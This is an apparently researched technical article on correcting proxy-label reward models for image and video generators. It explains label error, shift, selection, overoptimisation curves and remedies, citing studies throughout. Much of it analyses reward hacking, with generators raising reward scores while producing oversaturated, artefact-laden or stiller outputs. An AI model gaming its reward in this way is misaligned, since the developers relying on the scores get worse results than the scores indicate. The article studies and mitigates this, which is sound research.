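# Correcting reward models trained on proxy labels with sparse live human preference data

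## Reward models, proxy labels and live human preferences

A reward model takes an output of a generative model (the generator), such as an image, a video clip or a piece of audio, and returns a score that should predict how much people would prefer it. Developers use these scores to train the generator. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many reward models learn from cheaper substitutes called proxy labels, such as the choices of another pretrained model. A reward model that learns wholly or mainly from proxy labels is a proxy reward model. A generator trained against a proxy reward model can earn higher scores without a matching increase in how much people like its outputs, a failure called reward hacking. Developers can try to correct the proxy reward model with a small number of human comparisons, collected either before the generator's training starts or during training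 on the generator's current outputs.

### The training loop

Most current image and video generators are diffusion or flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures and teach a neural network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a picture over many small steps. A flow-matching model learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which to move from noise towards data, and usually needs fewer steps.

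*TeleBoost* (2026), a report on training video generators, summarizes the training loop as "sample → evaluate → update". For example, given the prompt "a dog catches a frisbee on a beach", the generator might make four clips, which the reward model scores 2, 3, 3 and 4. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns such scores into a training signal by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which here gives about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update then makes the top clip more probable and the bottom clip less probable. The slightly changed generator makes new clips, and the loop repeats.

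The generator's training depends only on how each clip scores relative to the others in its group, so overrating all four clips by the same amount has no effect. A reward model that ranks the clips wrongly moves the generator in the wrong direction.

Flow models follow a single fixed path from a given starting noise. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step, so that every step has a probability that training can raise or lower.

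Training usually includes a brake as well. With $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for the output, $\pi_\theta$ for the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of it from before training, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has moved from the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the generator's output close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. When Liu and colleagues removed it while training for human preference, image quality held up but variety collapsed.

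### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two outputs made for the same prompt. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,A)}}{e^{r(c,A)} + e^{r(c,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big),$$

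where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If clip A has a reward 1.0 higher than clip B, the model predicts that A wins $1/(1+e^{-1})$ of the comparisons, or 73%. The other 27% go to B, so a single label for B need not be a mistake. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, which means that comparisons can only ever fix differences in reward.

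The reward model learns by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big)\big],$$

with $x_w$ for the winner of a pair and $x_l$ for the loser. A gap of 1.0 in favour of the winner costs 0.31. The same gap in favour of the loser costs 1.31, and a gap of zero costs 0.69.

Pairwise comparisons seem to carry more information than absolute scores. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators compare clips and rate each one from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on the comparisons were more accurate than those trained on the ratings at every training set size. Annotators could often tell apart two clips they had given the same rating. However, the plain Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, and it assigned sizeable reward gaps to many pairs that the annotators had called equal.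 An extension with a separate probability for ties fixed most of this.

The loss does not depend on where a label came from. If a pretrained model made the choices, the fitted reward predicts that model's choices, including any consistent errors. More labels of the same kind make the prediction more precise but do not correct those errors.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution, in which the generator's probabilities equal the frozen copy's probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. Turning this round expresses the reward through the generator itself, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

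$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right)\right],$$

so training on pairs directly raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The versions for diffusion and flow models replace the probabilities with errors: they compare how well the generator and the frozen copy predict the noise, or the velocity, for each output in the pair. DPO does not escape the problem of proxy labels. A wrong label goes straight into the generator's loss, with no reward model in between that a developer could inspect.

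### What makes a label a proxy

A proxy label is a preference label or score from a substitute for the human judgement that the developer actually wants. To tell whether a label is a proxy, one has to know which judgement it replaces. Some sources use "proxy" more broadly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as optimising only a proxy for human preferences, because the reward model is always an approximation. That is true even when every label comes from the right people looking at the right outputs, in which case the labels are not proxies in the sense used here.

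An automatic similarity score is a simple source of proxy labels. *CLIPScore* (2021) measures how well an image and a text match by taking the cosine similarity of their representations in a pretrained network, then multiplying by 2.5 because the raw values mostly fall between zero and 0.4. It was designed to judge captions. If someone scores two generated images against a prompt and labels the higher-scoring one the winner, the label replaces a person's opinion of which image fits the prompt better. The label is an even less direct substitute for a person's opinion of which image is better overall, since an image can match the prompt and still be ugly.

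A model judge is a vision-language or other pretrained model that is asked which of two outputs is better. Its answers are also proxy labels, even when it is asked exactly the question a person would have answered. The usual reason for using a model judge is cost. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which a language model labels pairs throughout training because paying people to do so would be prohibitively expensive.

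Whether clicks on an advert are a proxy depends on what the developer wants. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) pairs two images for the same product and trains a reward model on their click-through rates, the share of viewers who clicked. If the developer wants to know which image people find better, a click is a proxy. It also isn't a human label in the sense of a choice between two outputs, since the viewer may have seen only one of them. But if an advertiser wants clicks, they are close to the target, and even a careful human rating of image quality would be a proxy. *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026) takes this view. It reports that common criteria of image quality correlate only loosely with business performance, and it builds its training pairs from clicks on its own online adverts.

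The most confusing case is a set of old human labels on a weaker generator's outputs. Liu and colleagues address this problem in video. Earlier preference datasets held short, low-resolution clips full of glitches. Reward models trained on them can over-penalise glitches that newer generators have mostly stopped making, while missing fine detail and motion over longer stretches. An annotator who preferred the clip with less flicker judged that pair correctly, and the answer is still a genuine human label for that pair. It becomes a proxy when a developer uses it in place of a judgement about two new clips that don't flicker, because the annotator never compared clips like those. Liu and colleagues built a new dataset of 182,000 labelled pairs from twelve generators, which is far from sparse and will also become outdated as generators improve.

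### Sparse, live, on-policy and online

People often confuse four properties of preference data. Human labels are *sparse* when they cover only a small share of the pairs that have proxy labels. They are *live* when they judge the current generator's outputs and return early enough to affect the same training run or deployment. Preference data is *on-policy* when the labeller sees outputs from the model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the "policy". Training is *online* when it takes in new data as it arrives, whoever or whatever supplies the labels.

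Papers use "online", "offline" and "on-policy" in different ways. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition, and that some researchers count training against a fixed reward model as offline because its scores cannot reflect a changing world. In the strict sense, training is on-policy when the data for each update come from the most recent version of the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a looser sense for preference data, which only requires outputs from the current family of models. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), a report on a commercial video generator, fits the looser sense because the developers collected human labels on clips from different stages of their own model.

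*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses few human labels in its first stage, which has none of the other three properties. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO on 50,000 of the 851,293 stored human comparisons in a public image dataset, about 6%. The model's score on PickScore, an automatic predictor of human preference, rose from 20.62 to 20.80, while DPO on the full dataset reached 21.07. In later rounds the generator ranked its own new images and trained on those rankings, which raised the score to 21.00. Those rounds are online and on-policy, but no person labelled anything new. SAIL's human labels are few but not sparse by the definition above, because the 6% is a share of a larger set of human labels, and the later rounds added roughly 50,000 machine-labelled pairs, about as many as the human ones.

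The original DPO recipe is loosely on-policy without being online. It is to sample pairs of outputs from the starting model, have people label them, and then train on that fixed set. The labels describe the model's own outputs at the first update, but become outdated as the model changes. Strictly on-policy training is always online, because each update needs fresh outputs, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *BPO*.

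In their own experiments on text models, Xu and colleagues tested the reverse case, online training that is not on-policy. They held the total number of labels constant and varied how often they collected them. With two rounds of collection, the model trained mostly on outputs from an earlier version of itself, and its win rate against human-written summaries was 80.2%, compared with 72.0% for DPO with a single round. The gain has two causes, though, because they also changed which frozen copy the model had to stay near. A reward model replaced the human annotators in both the labelling and the final evaluation.

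A live preference must concern the current generator and arrive in time to matter, so in training, live labels always have the other two properties of timing as well. Live labels can occur alone during deployment, as when a user picks the better of two clips and so affects what the system delivers, even if nobody trains on the choice. Live labels need not be sparse. Rapidata, a company that sells human labelling, claims that it can return human rankings within seconds at every training step (Rapidata's *Online RLHF*). The combination of new data and current outputs without a live human is much more common. *OnlineVPO* (2024) samples clips from the generator during training, ranks them with a video reward model and updates by DPO. Flow-GRPO scores fresh images with PickScore, whose human comparisons all predate the run, so for those images the comparisons are old human labels of the kind just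 described.

In *HERO* (2024), a human evaluator picks out the good images in each batch from the generator and names the best, and the method converts those choices into a continuous reward for the next update. The labels are live and few, but there is no proxy reward for them to correct. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, come closer to correcting a proxy reward with sparse live human feedback. They train a text model against a proxy reward, stop when an expert's scores begin to fall, collect the expert's feedback on the model's current outputs, update the proxy and continue. Their expert is a stronger language model rather than a person, so the result tests the procedure but doesn't show how it would work with real human labels.

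### A running example

Suppose a team training a text-to-video generator has 10,000 pairs of generated clips, each pair made for one prompt, and a model judge has labelled every pair. The team picks 200 pairs at random and has people label those too. These human labels are sparse, covering 2% of the pairs, and the other 9,800 pairs have only a proxy label. The human label matches the judge's on 160 of the 200 pairs, or 80%. At that rate, the judge's label would differ from the human one on about 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs. With a sample of 200, though, the true agreement rate could easily be five or six points higher or lower.

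The numbers are invented, but 80% is realistic. *VGI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, removed pairs on which two annotators contradicted each other, then found 69% to 80% agreement between a model judge and people, depending on the subject and the skill tested. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) checked the judge that supplied its training reward and found 72% to 100% agreement across six kinds of task, with the lowest figure for procedural knowledge.

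Such rates depend heavily on how agreement is measured. In *Loupe* (2026), where every comparison had to have a winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the majority of five raters on 87.67% of 300 pairs. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), the same model matched individual human votes only 52% of the time. Its comparisons had four possible outcomes, so guessing would succeed less often, and human disagreement limited the achievable rate to 77%. The tasks differed too. A judge's reported accuracy of 87% is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another set of clips.

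The pattern of the 40 disagreements in the example matters more than their rate. If they are scattered at random, they mostly add noise, and the reward model can average much of it out. If 30 of them are pairs in which the judge chose the clip with less movement, the reward model will learn to favour stillness, and the generator will learn to produce stiller clips. Distinguishing these cases requires the 200 pairs with both judge and human labels, because the judge's 10,000 labels contain no human answers. Those 200 pairs also allow a corrected estimate of what people would have chosen across the whole set.

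Those 200 labels are live only if the team collects them during training. Labels collected before training starts are sparse but stored, and they become less informative about the generator as it changes. The team could instead collect labels on clips that the generator has just made, for example 50 labels at each of four points in the run. This would use the same number of human labels, but training would have to wait for them, and each batch would be a quarter of the size.

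## How reward models trained on proxy labels fail

Training a generator on a proxy reward model can go wrong because some of the model's training labels are wrong (label error), because the generator moves away from the outputs those labels covered (shift), or because training favors high-scoring outputs, including some that are scored too high by mistake (selection). These problems usually occur together, but it helps to separate them because a remedy for one may not fix the others, and only some remedies need more human labels.

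### Label error

Suppose people prefer clip A to clip B with probability $P$, and a model judge reverses the human answer at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of occasions. The judge prefers A either when people do and no flip occurs, or when people prefer B and a flip does occur:

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a 0.70 preference for A becomes 0.62. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, A still wins most comparisons, but by a smaller margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the clips shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. Measuring the weaker preference equally well takes about 2.8 times as many labels, which is affordable when labels are cheap.

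Errors tied to a feature of the outputs are worse than random ones. Suppose that clip A has more movement than clip B and that people prefer A with probability 0.70. The judge picks B in 40% of the comparisons where people chose A, and agrees with people whenever they chose B. It then prefers A with probability only 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42, so B comes out ahead. The judge disagrees with people on 28% of these comparisons, but random flips at the same rate would have left A ahead at 0.59. Human labels can also have this kind of bias, since raters tend to favour slow motion.

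### Shift

A reward model can also fail when every label is correct, because training only constrains its scores on outputs similar to those in its data. Its scores on other outputs are extrapolations, which can be wrong.

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how distribution shift affects video reward models. They trained the models on people's pass-or-fail judgements of 250,000 videos, then tested them on videos from other generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0. Accuracy at judging whether a clip matched its prompt fell from 79% on familiar videos to 60% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on physical plausibility and deformed subjects didn't fall (78% and 80%). So the damage from shift depends on what the reward model has to judge. This test used stored human labels and compared different generators, whereas during training the shift happens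 within one generator as it changes.

Old training data may also explain some biases in widely used image reward models. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Although all three models were trained on human comparisons, they attribute much of the mismatch with human preferences to coarse criteria and training data from outdated generators.

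### Selection

Selecting outputs by their reward model score does damage even if the generator never changes. Suppose a team generates 100 clips for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Each clip has a true quality $T$ and a scoring error $E$, which are independent standard normal variables. The reward model's score is $S = T + E$.

The best of 100 standard normal draws is on average 2.51 above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so on average half of the winning score is error and the winner's expected quality is about 1.77. With perfect scoring, the winner's expected quality would be 2.51. The reward model was unbiased across the 100 clips, but it overrated the chosen clip by 1.77 on average because overrated clips are more likely to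 win.

If the error has standard deviation $s$, the winner's expected quality is $2.51/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Larger errors lower this value, but it stays above the expected quality of a randomly chosen clip. Choosing from more clips raises it. When $s=1$, it increases from 1.09 with 10 clips to 2.72 with 10,000, although the gap between score and quality also widens. Normal, independent errors therefore explain why reward-model scores are too high, but not why a generator gets worse.

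Rare, large errors can explain why searching through more clips can produce a worse one. Suppose 1% of clips also contain a glitch that is unrelated to quality but earns 10 extra points from the reward model. With 10 clips, there is usually no glitch, and the expected quality of the top-scoring clip is about 0.99. With 100 clips, there is a 63% chance of at least one glitch, and a glitched clip then nearly always wins, so expected quality falls to about 0.77.

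*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the extreme case where the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $r$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $r$. A very high score is then almost always due to error. As selection grows stronger, the expected quality of the selected output returns to the starting model's average.

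Kwa and colleagues also proved that the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error above $r$ falls as $1/r^2$, so that one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A generator that makes such an output once in 10,000 samples and otherwise behaves as before gains about 100 points of average reward. Its divergence from the frozen copy is only about $10^{-4} \times \ln(10^{8}) \approx 0.002$. If the tail fell as $e^{-r}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 100. They also show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty improves true quality without limit.

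They then measured the tails of several open reward models for text and found them consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are therefore only a possible cause of reward hacking. Reward hacking can also happen without them, since the generators in the image experiments below exploit rewards that have a fixed maximum.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the standard picture of how quality rises and then falls. Human evaluation at every stage would have been too expensive, so a large reward model for text played the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each of these, and tracked what the large model thought of the results. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

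$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then declines, while the smaller reward model's own score keeps going up. Bigger reward models and more labels made the decline milder. The labels came directly from the judge that defined quality, so a biased substitute judge was not the problem. The decline came from imperfect learning, shift and selection.

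The experiment is now four years old and did not involve images or people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later reported similar declines in text models trained with DPO and related methods, sometimes before they had completed one pass through the data.

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, against an updated version of HPSv2 using three existing methods. Five human annotators rated the output for each of 500 prompts.

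| Training method | HPS score | Rated "excellent" overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 3.7% |

Every method raised the reward and lowered the share of images that people rated excellent, though DRaFT's drop could be due to chance. The reward was learned from stored human comparisons, so this is direct evidence of reward hacking with old human labels, but the experiment did not test labels from a model judge.

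### Reward hacking in text-to-image training

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared what different rewards do to the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces text. They used four reward settings:

- HPS, which predicts human preference;
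- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt;
- HPS and GDino together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and results were measured with eight automatic metrics. Each reward mostly improved the metrics related to it. Training on GDino or ORM lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. Training on HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered those for composition and prompt matching, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which none of the runs trained on directly, did not rise consistently under any reward.

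The flaws in the images depended on the reward used in training. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, while training on GDino or ORM produced plain scenes built around one object. Adding GDino to HPS made training steadier but did not remove the oversaturation. All four settings also produced malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

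To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which people had judged one image free of artefacts and the other flawed. They checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half right.

| Reward model | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
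| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Reward models with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, but when its scores differed it was right 46 times out of 59. Artefacts mostly don't affect its score, so training against it does not push the generator to avoid them. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image the higher score in most pairs, so training against them could encourage flaws.

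Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the question is optimised. An automatic procedure takes images that the model has misjudged, uses a language model to analyse the errors and rewrite the question, keeps the best-scoring versions and repeats. This needs only about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward is in effect an additive correction learned from a small number of human judgements. People judged single images rather than pairs, and did so before training began, so the experiment tests correction with few human labels but not with live ones.

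Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The aesthetic score fell by 0.06 to 0.07 for both models, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less saturated colours.

GPT-4o assigns the WISE scores, and no people evaluated the trained generators. The scores also complicate the account of hacking, because training on HPS alone lowered realism only in the larger model, from 0.55 to 0.47. It raised the small Janus-Pro's realism above its starting score of 0.36, despite the artefacts. The 80% accuracy on artefact pairs may also be too high, since Hong and colleagues do not report keeping the test pairs separate from the images used to tune the question. ArtifactReward is itself a model judge, so a generator could learn to exploit it in a longer training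 run.

### Reward spikes and human motion in video

Lian and colleagues trace some reward hacking to how reward models learn from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss favors a wide score gap between good and bad clips but doesn't limit the gaps among good ones. If a good clip happens to contain a feature that easily separates good clips from bad, the reward model can score that clip far higher than other good ones. A generator trained on these scores will learn to produce that feature.

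Their solution adds pairs in which both clips passed. For these the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta r),$$

with $\Delta r$ for the difference between the two rewards. It is smallest when the rewards are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The method doesn't treat two failed clips as a tie, because one can be much worse than the other. It also suits only criteria for which two passes really are equivalent.

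Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%. But when Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video generator, against each version, the one with ties produced better results. An automatic measure of how realistic people look rose from 0.84 before training to 0.87 without ties and 0.90 with them. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model behaves once a generator is trained on it, because the set contains few of the extreme outputs that training selects for.

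Lian and colleagues attribute the improvement to preventing the "massive" positive training signals that outliers otherwise receive. This can't be quite right for their set-up, which divides scores by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, no clip can score more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, however high its raw score. Instead, an outlier squeezes the other seven scores together, so the differences among them hardly affect training. No person evaluated the trained generators, so it remains unclear whether viewers would notice the improvement.

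The same work addresses random label error. Five annotators agreed 77% of the time when they judged single videos as pass or fail, and 55% of the time when they compared two videos. Part of this gap is due to chance, because the reported chance-corrected scores imply that annotators would agree by luck about 55% of the time on pass or fail but only about 30% on comparisons. After correction, agreement is 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. Pass-or-fail labels still look more consistent, but they don't record which of two acceptable videos is better.

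Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RealDPO* that video reward models misjudge complex human movement. Their direct evidence is one illustrated example where a reward model and an automatic action metric disagree with a person about an unnatural clip. Their user study is more informative. Ten testers evaluated videos that CogVideoX-5B, an image-to-video generator, produced for 18 prompts before and after several kinds of training. One version was trained on preferences from VideoAlign, Liu and colleagues' video reward model.

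| Motion quality | People | Model judge (Qwen2-VL) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.6 | 90.2 |
| Trained with VideoAlign | 57.2 | 92.0 |
| Trained with RealDPO | 71.0 | 91.7 |

Human raters judged motion to be worse after training with VideoAlign, while the model judge rated it better. A separate measure of how much the videos moved fell from 55.6 to 50.0. These results are weak because they come from 18 prompts. The human scores are also useful mainly for ranking the methods. The main text describes them as win rates, but the five methods average well above 50 on each criterion, which is impossible for ordinary win rates.

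RealDPO uses no reward model. It applies DPO with real videos as winners and the generator's own videos as losers. This avoids reward-model errors, but the labels are still proxies because nobody compared the two videos in each pair. It is usually safe to assume that the real video is better for human movement. But real footage also differs from generated footage in lighting, sharpness and camera work, and the generator will learn those differences too.

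### Failures that come from the optimiser

The evidence so far suggests that the reward is at fault, but *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao et al., August 2026) argues that the training method can ruin outputs even when every label is correct.

In Han and colleagues' simplest experiment, which uses no images, a small flow-matching network learns to generate points on a curved surface with two bumps and a dip between them. They define every point on a bump as preferred to every point in the dip, so the labels contain no errors. They then train the network on pairs of such points with FlowDPO, the version of DPO for flow models. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1, 92% of the generated points end up above or below the bumps, but none of them is still on the surface. Han and colleagues call this manifold drift, where the manifold is the set of outputs that the pretrained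 generator can produce.

This happens because FlowDPO's loss falls both when the network predicts the winner's velocity better than the frozen copy does and when it predicts the loser's velocity worse. A prediction can only become so accurate, but its error can grow without limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making predictions near the losers worse. Nothing in the loss keeps the resulting points on the surface.

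| Training method | In the preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$ | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary training on winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO, $\beta = 1$ | 92.7% | 92.2% |

A stronger penalty keeps the points on the surface but largely prevents the network from learning the preference. ThermoDPO, Han and colleagues' method, adds a term that penalises poor predictions for winners, so the network learns the preference and the points stay on the surface. Training on the winners alone does nearly as well, and after ten times as many steps it reaches 97.5% and 96.5%.

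For real images, Han and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then used text-recognition software to pick a winner and a loser based on how accurately each image displayed the requested words. Every method was trained on these same pure proxy labels.

| Training method | Text accuracy (the reward) | GenEval (objects and layout) | HPSv3 (predicted preference) |
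|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| FlowDPO with a KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

FlowDPO scored lower on the reward than training only on winners, so reward hacking cannot fully explain its poor images, and the optimiser must be part of the cause. But this comparison depends on how strongly the prompt guides generation. With weaker guidance, FlowDPO had the highest text accuracy of all, 0.93, but lower image quality than winners-only training, which looks like ordinary reward hacking.

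ThermoDPO's main reported result, an average gain of 16%, includes text accuracy, the metric it was trained to improve. On the other three metrics, its average gain is 5.5%, compared with 9.0% for training on winners only. The human comparison of outputs covered only 30 prompts, and the single annotator was one of the paper's authors.

Han and colleagues call drift "a root cause" of reward hacking, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They prove that a training step leaves the surface if it pushes a point in any direction perpendicular to it. This holds for any loss, so it shows that drift is possible, but not that preference training is especially prone to it. The text-recognition reward also scores only the words in an image, and they acknowledge that drift is much harder to notice with a reward such as PickScore, which scores the whole picture. They tested only training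 on a fixed dataset, not online training.

Other results suggest that the problem lies in the reward. Janus-Pro is not a flow model and predicts no velocity, yet Hong and colleagues saw distorted images from it under every reward they tried. Shen and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed the optimiser, but none of their optimisers made people happier with the images. Both accounts can be true, because the optimiser can damage a generator even when the labels are perfect, and a poor reward can damage it under several optimisers.

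Before paying for human labels, a team can check how its reward model scores the degraded outputs. If they score lower than the starting model's outputs, the reward model already ranks them correctly, and changing the optimiser is likely to help more than new labels. If they score higher, the reward model needs correcting.

### Remedies that need no new human labels

**Ensembles.** Averaging several reward models reduces errors that they don't share. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.24. With an error correlation of 0.5, four models would raise it only to 1.97, and adding more could not raise it above 2.05. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of text models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar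 mistakes.

Rewards that measure different things should share fewer errors, and combining them helps. In Hong and colleagues' larger model, training on HPS alone lowered the realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, while training on HPS and GDino together raised it to 0.57. But neither reward reliably penalises broken structures, so the combination doesn't either. Shen and colleagues add that mixing rewards with opposite biases, such as one that favours dark images and one that favours saturated ones, compromises between the biases and removes neither.

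**Bounded rewards.** Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which replaces the raw reward with

$$\sigma\big(r(c,x) - r(c,x_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is an output from the starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is the predicted probability that the new output beats the reference. An output 3 points better than the reference earns 0.95, and one 10 points better earns almost exactly 1, so there is little to gain from extreme scores. In their experiments on text models, PAR resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the data.

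PAR limits the damage from selection but doesn't change how the reward model ranks outputs, so a team picking the best of 100 clips would pick the same clip even without it. PAR can also lose its effect when training normalises scores within a group. If three clips score the same as the reference and a fourth scores 10 points higher, the fourth clip's normalised score is 1.73 with or without PAR. Bounding a reward also doesn't help if it ranks outputs wrongly. HPS is a similarity and ORM is a probability, so both already have fixed maximum scores, but Janus-Pro exploited both.

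**Staying near the starting model.** A KL penalty limits both shift and selection, but it applies equally to changes that improve quality and changes that increase error. In the earlier example, where quality and error are normally distributed, the best generator under a penalty of strength $\beta$ raises average quality and average error by $1/\beta$ each, so halving $\beta$ doubles both increases. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty in their text experiments worked much like stopping training early, in that it did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model.

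The penalty may help flow models more, because it also counteracts drift. When Han and colleagues used it with FlowDPO on real images, it restored most of the lost quality according to automatic metrics, and text accuracy rose to 0.92, but the images were still visibly degraded. In their surface experiment, the penalty also blocked most of the intended improvement. Training on winners, or adding a term for them, kept the points on the surface while blocking less of the improvement.

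**Rewards adjusted by text prompt.** Shen and colleagues developed a method that targets the bias itself. Image reward models such as HPS measure how similar an image's representation is to that of the prompt. Their method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), scores the same image against two versions of the prompt, one with words for a desired quality (such as "realistic") and one with words for an unwanted quality, and uses the difference:

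$$r(x) = f(x)\cdot(C_1 - C_2),$$

where $f(x)$ represents the image and $C_1$ and $C_2$ represent the two texts. Suppose an ordinary image scores 0.30 with the first text and 0.28 with the second, and a redder version of it scores 0.33 and 0.31. Both have a difference of 0.02, so the bonus for redness disappears.

In the FLUX experiment, SRPO increased the share of images that people rated excellent from 5.3% to 29.4%, while the ordinary HPS score stayed at 0.289. When Shen and colleagues tested their new sampling procedure with the plain reward, people rated only 3.9% of the images excellent. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the reward, which required no new labels or reward model.

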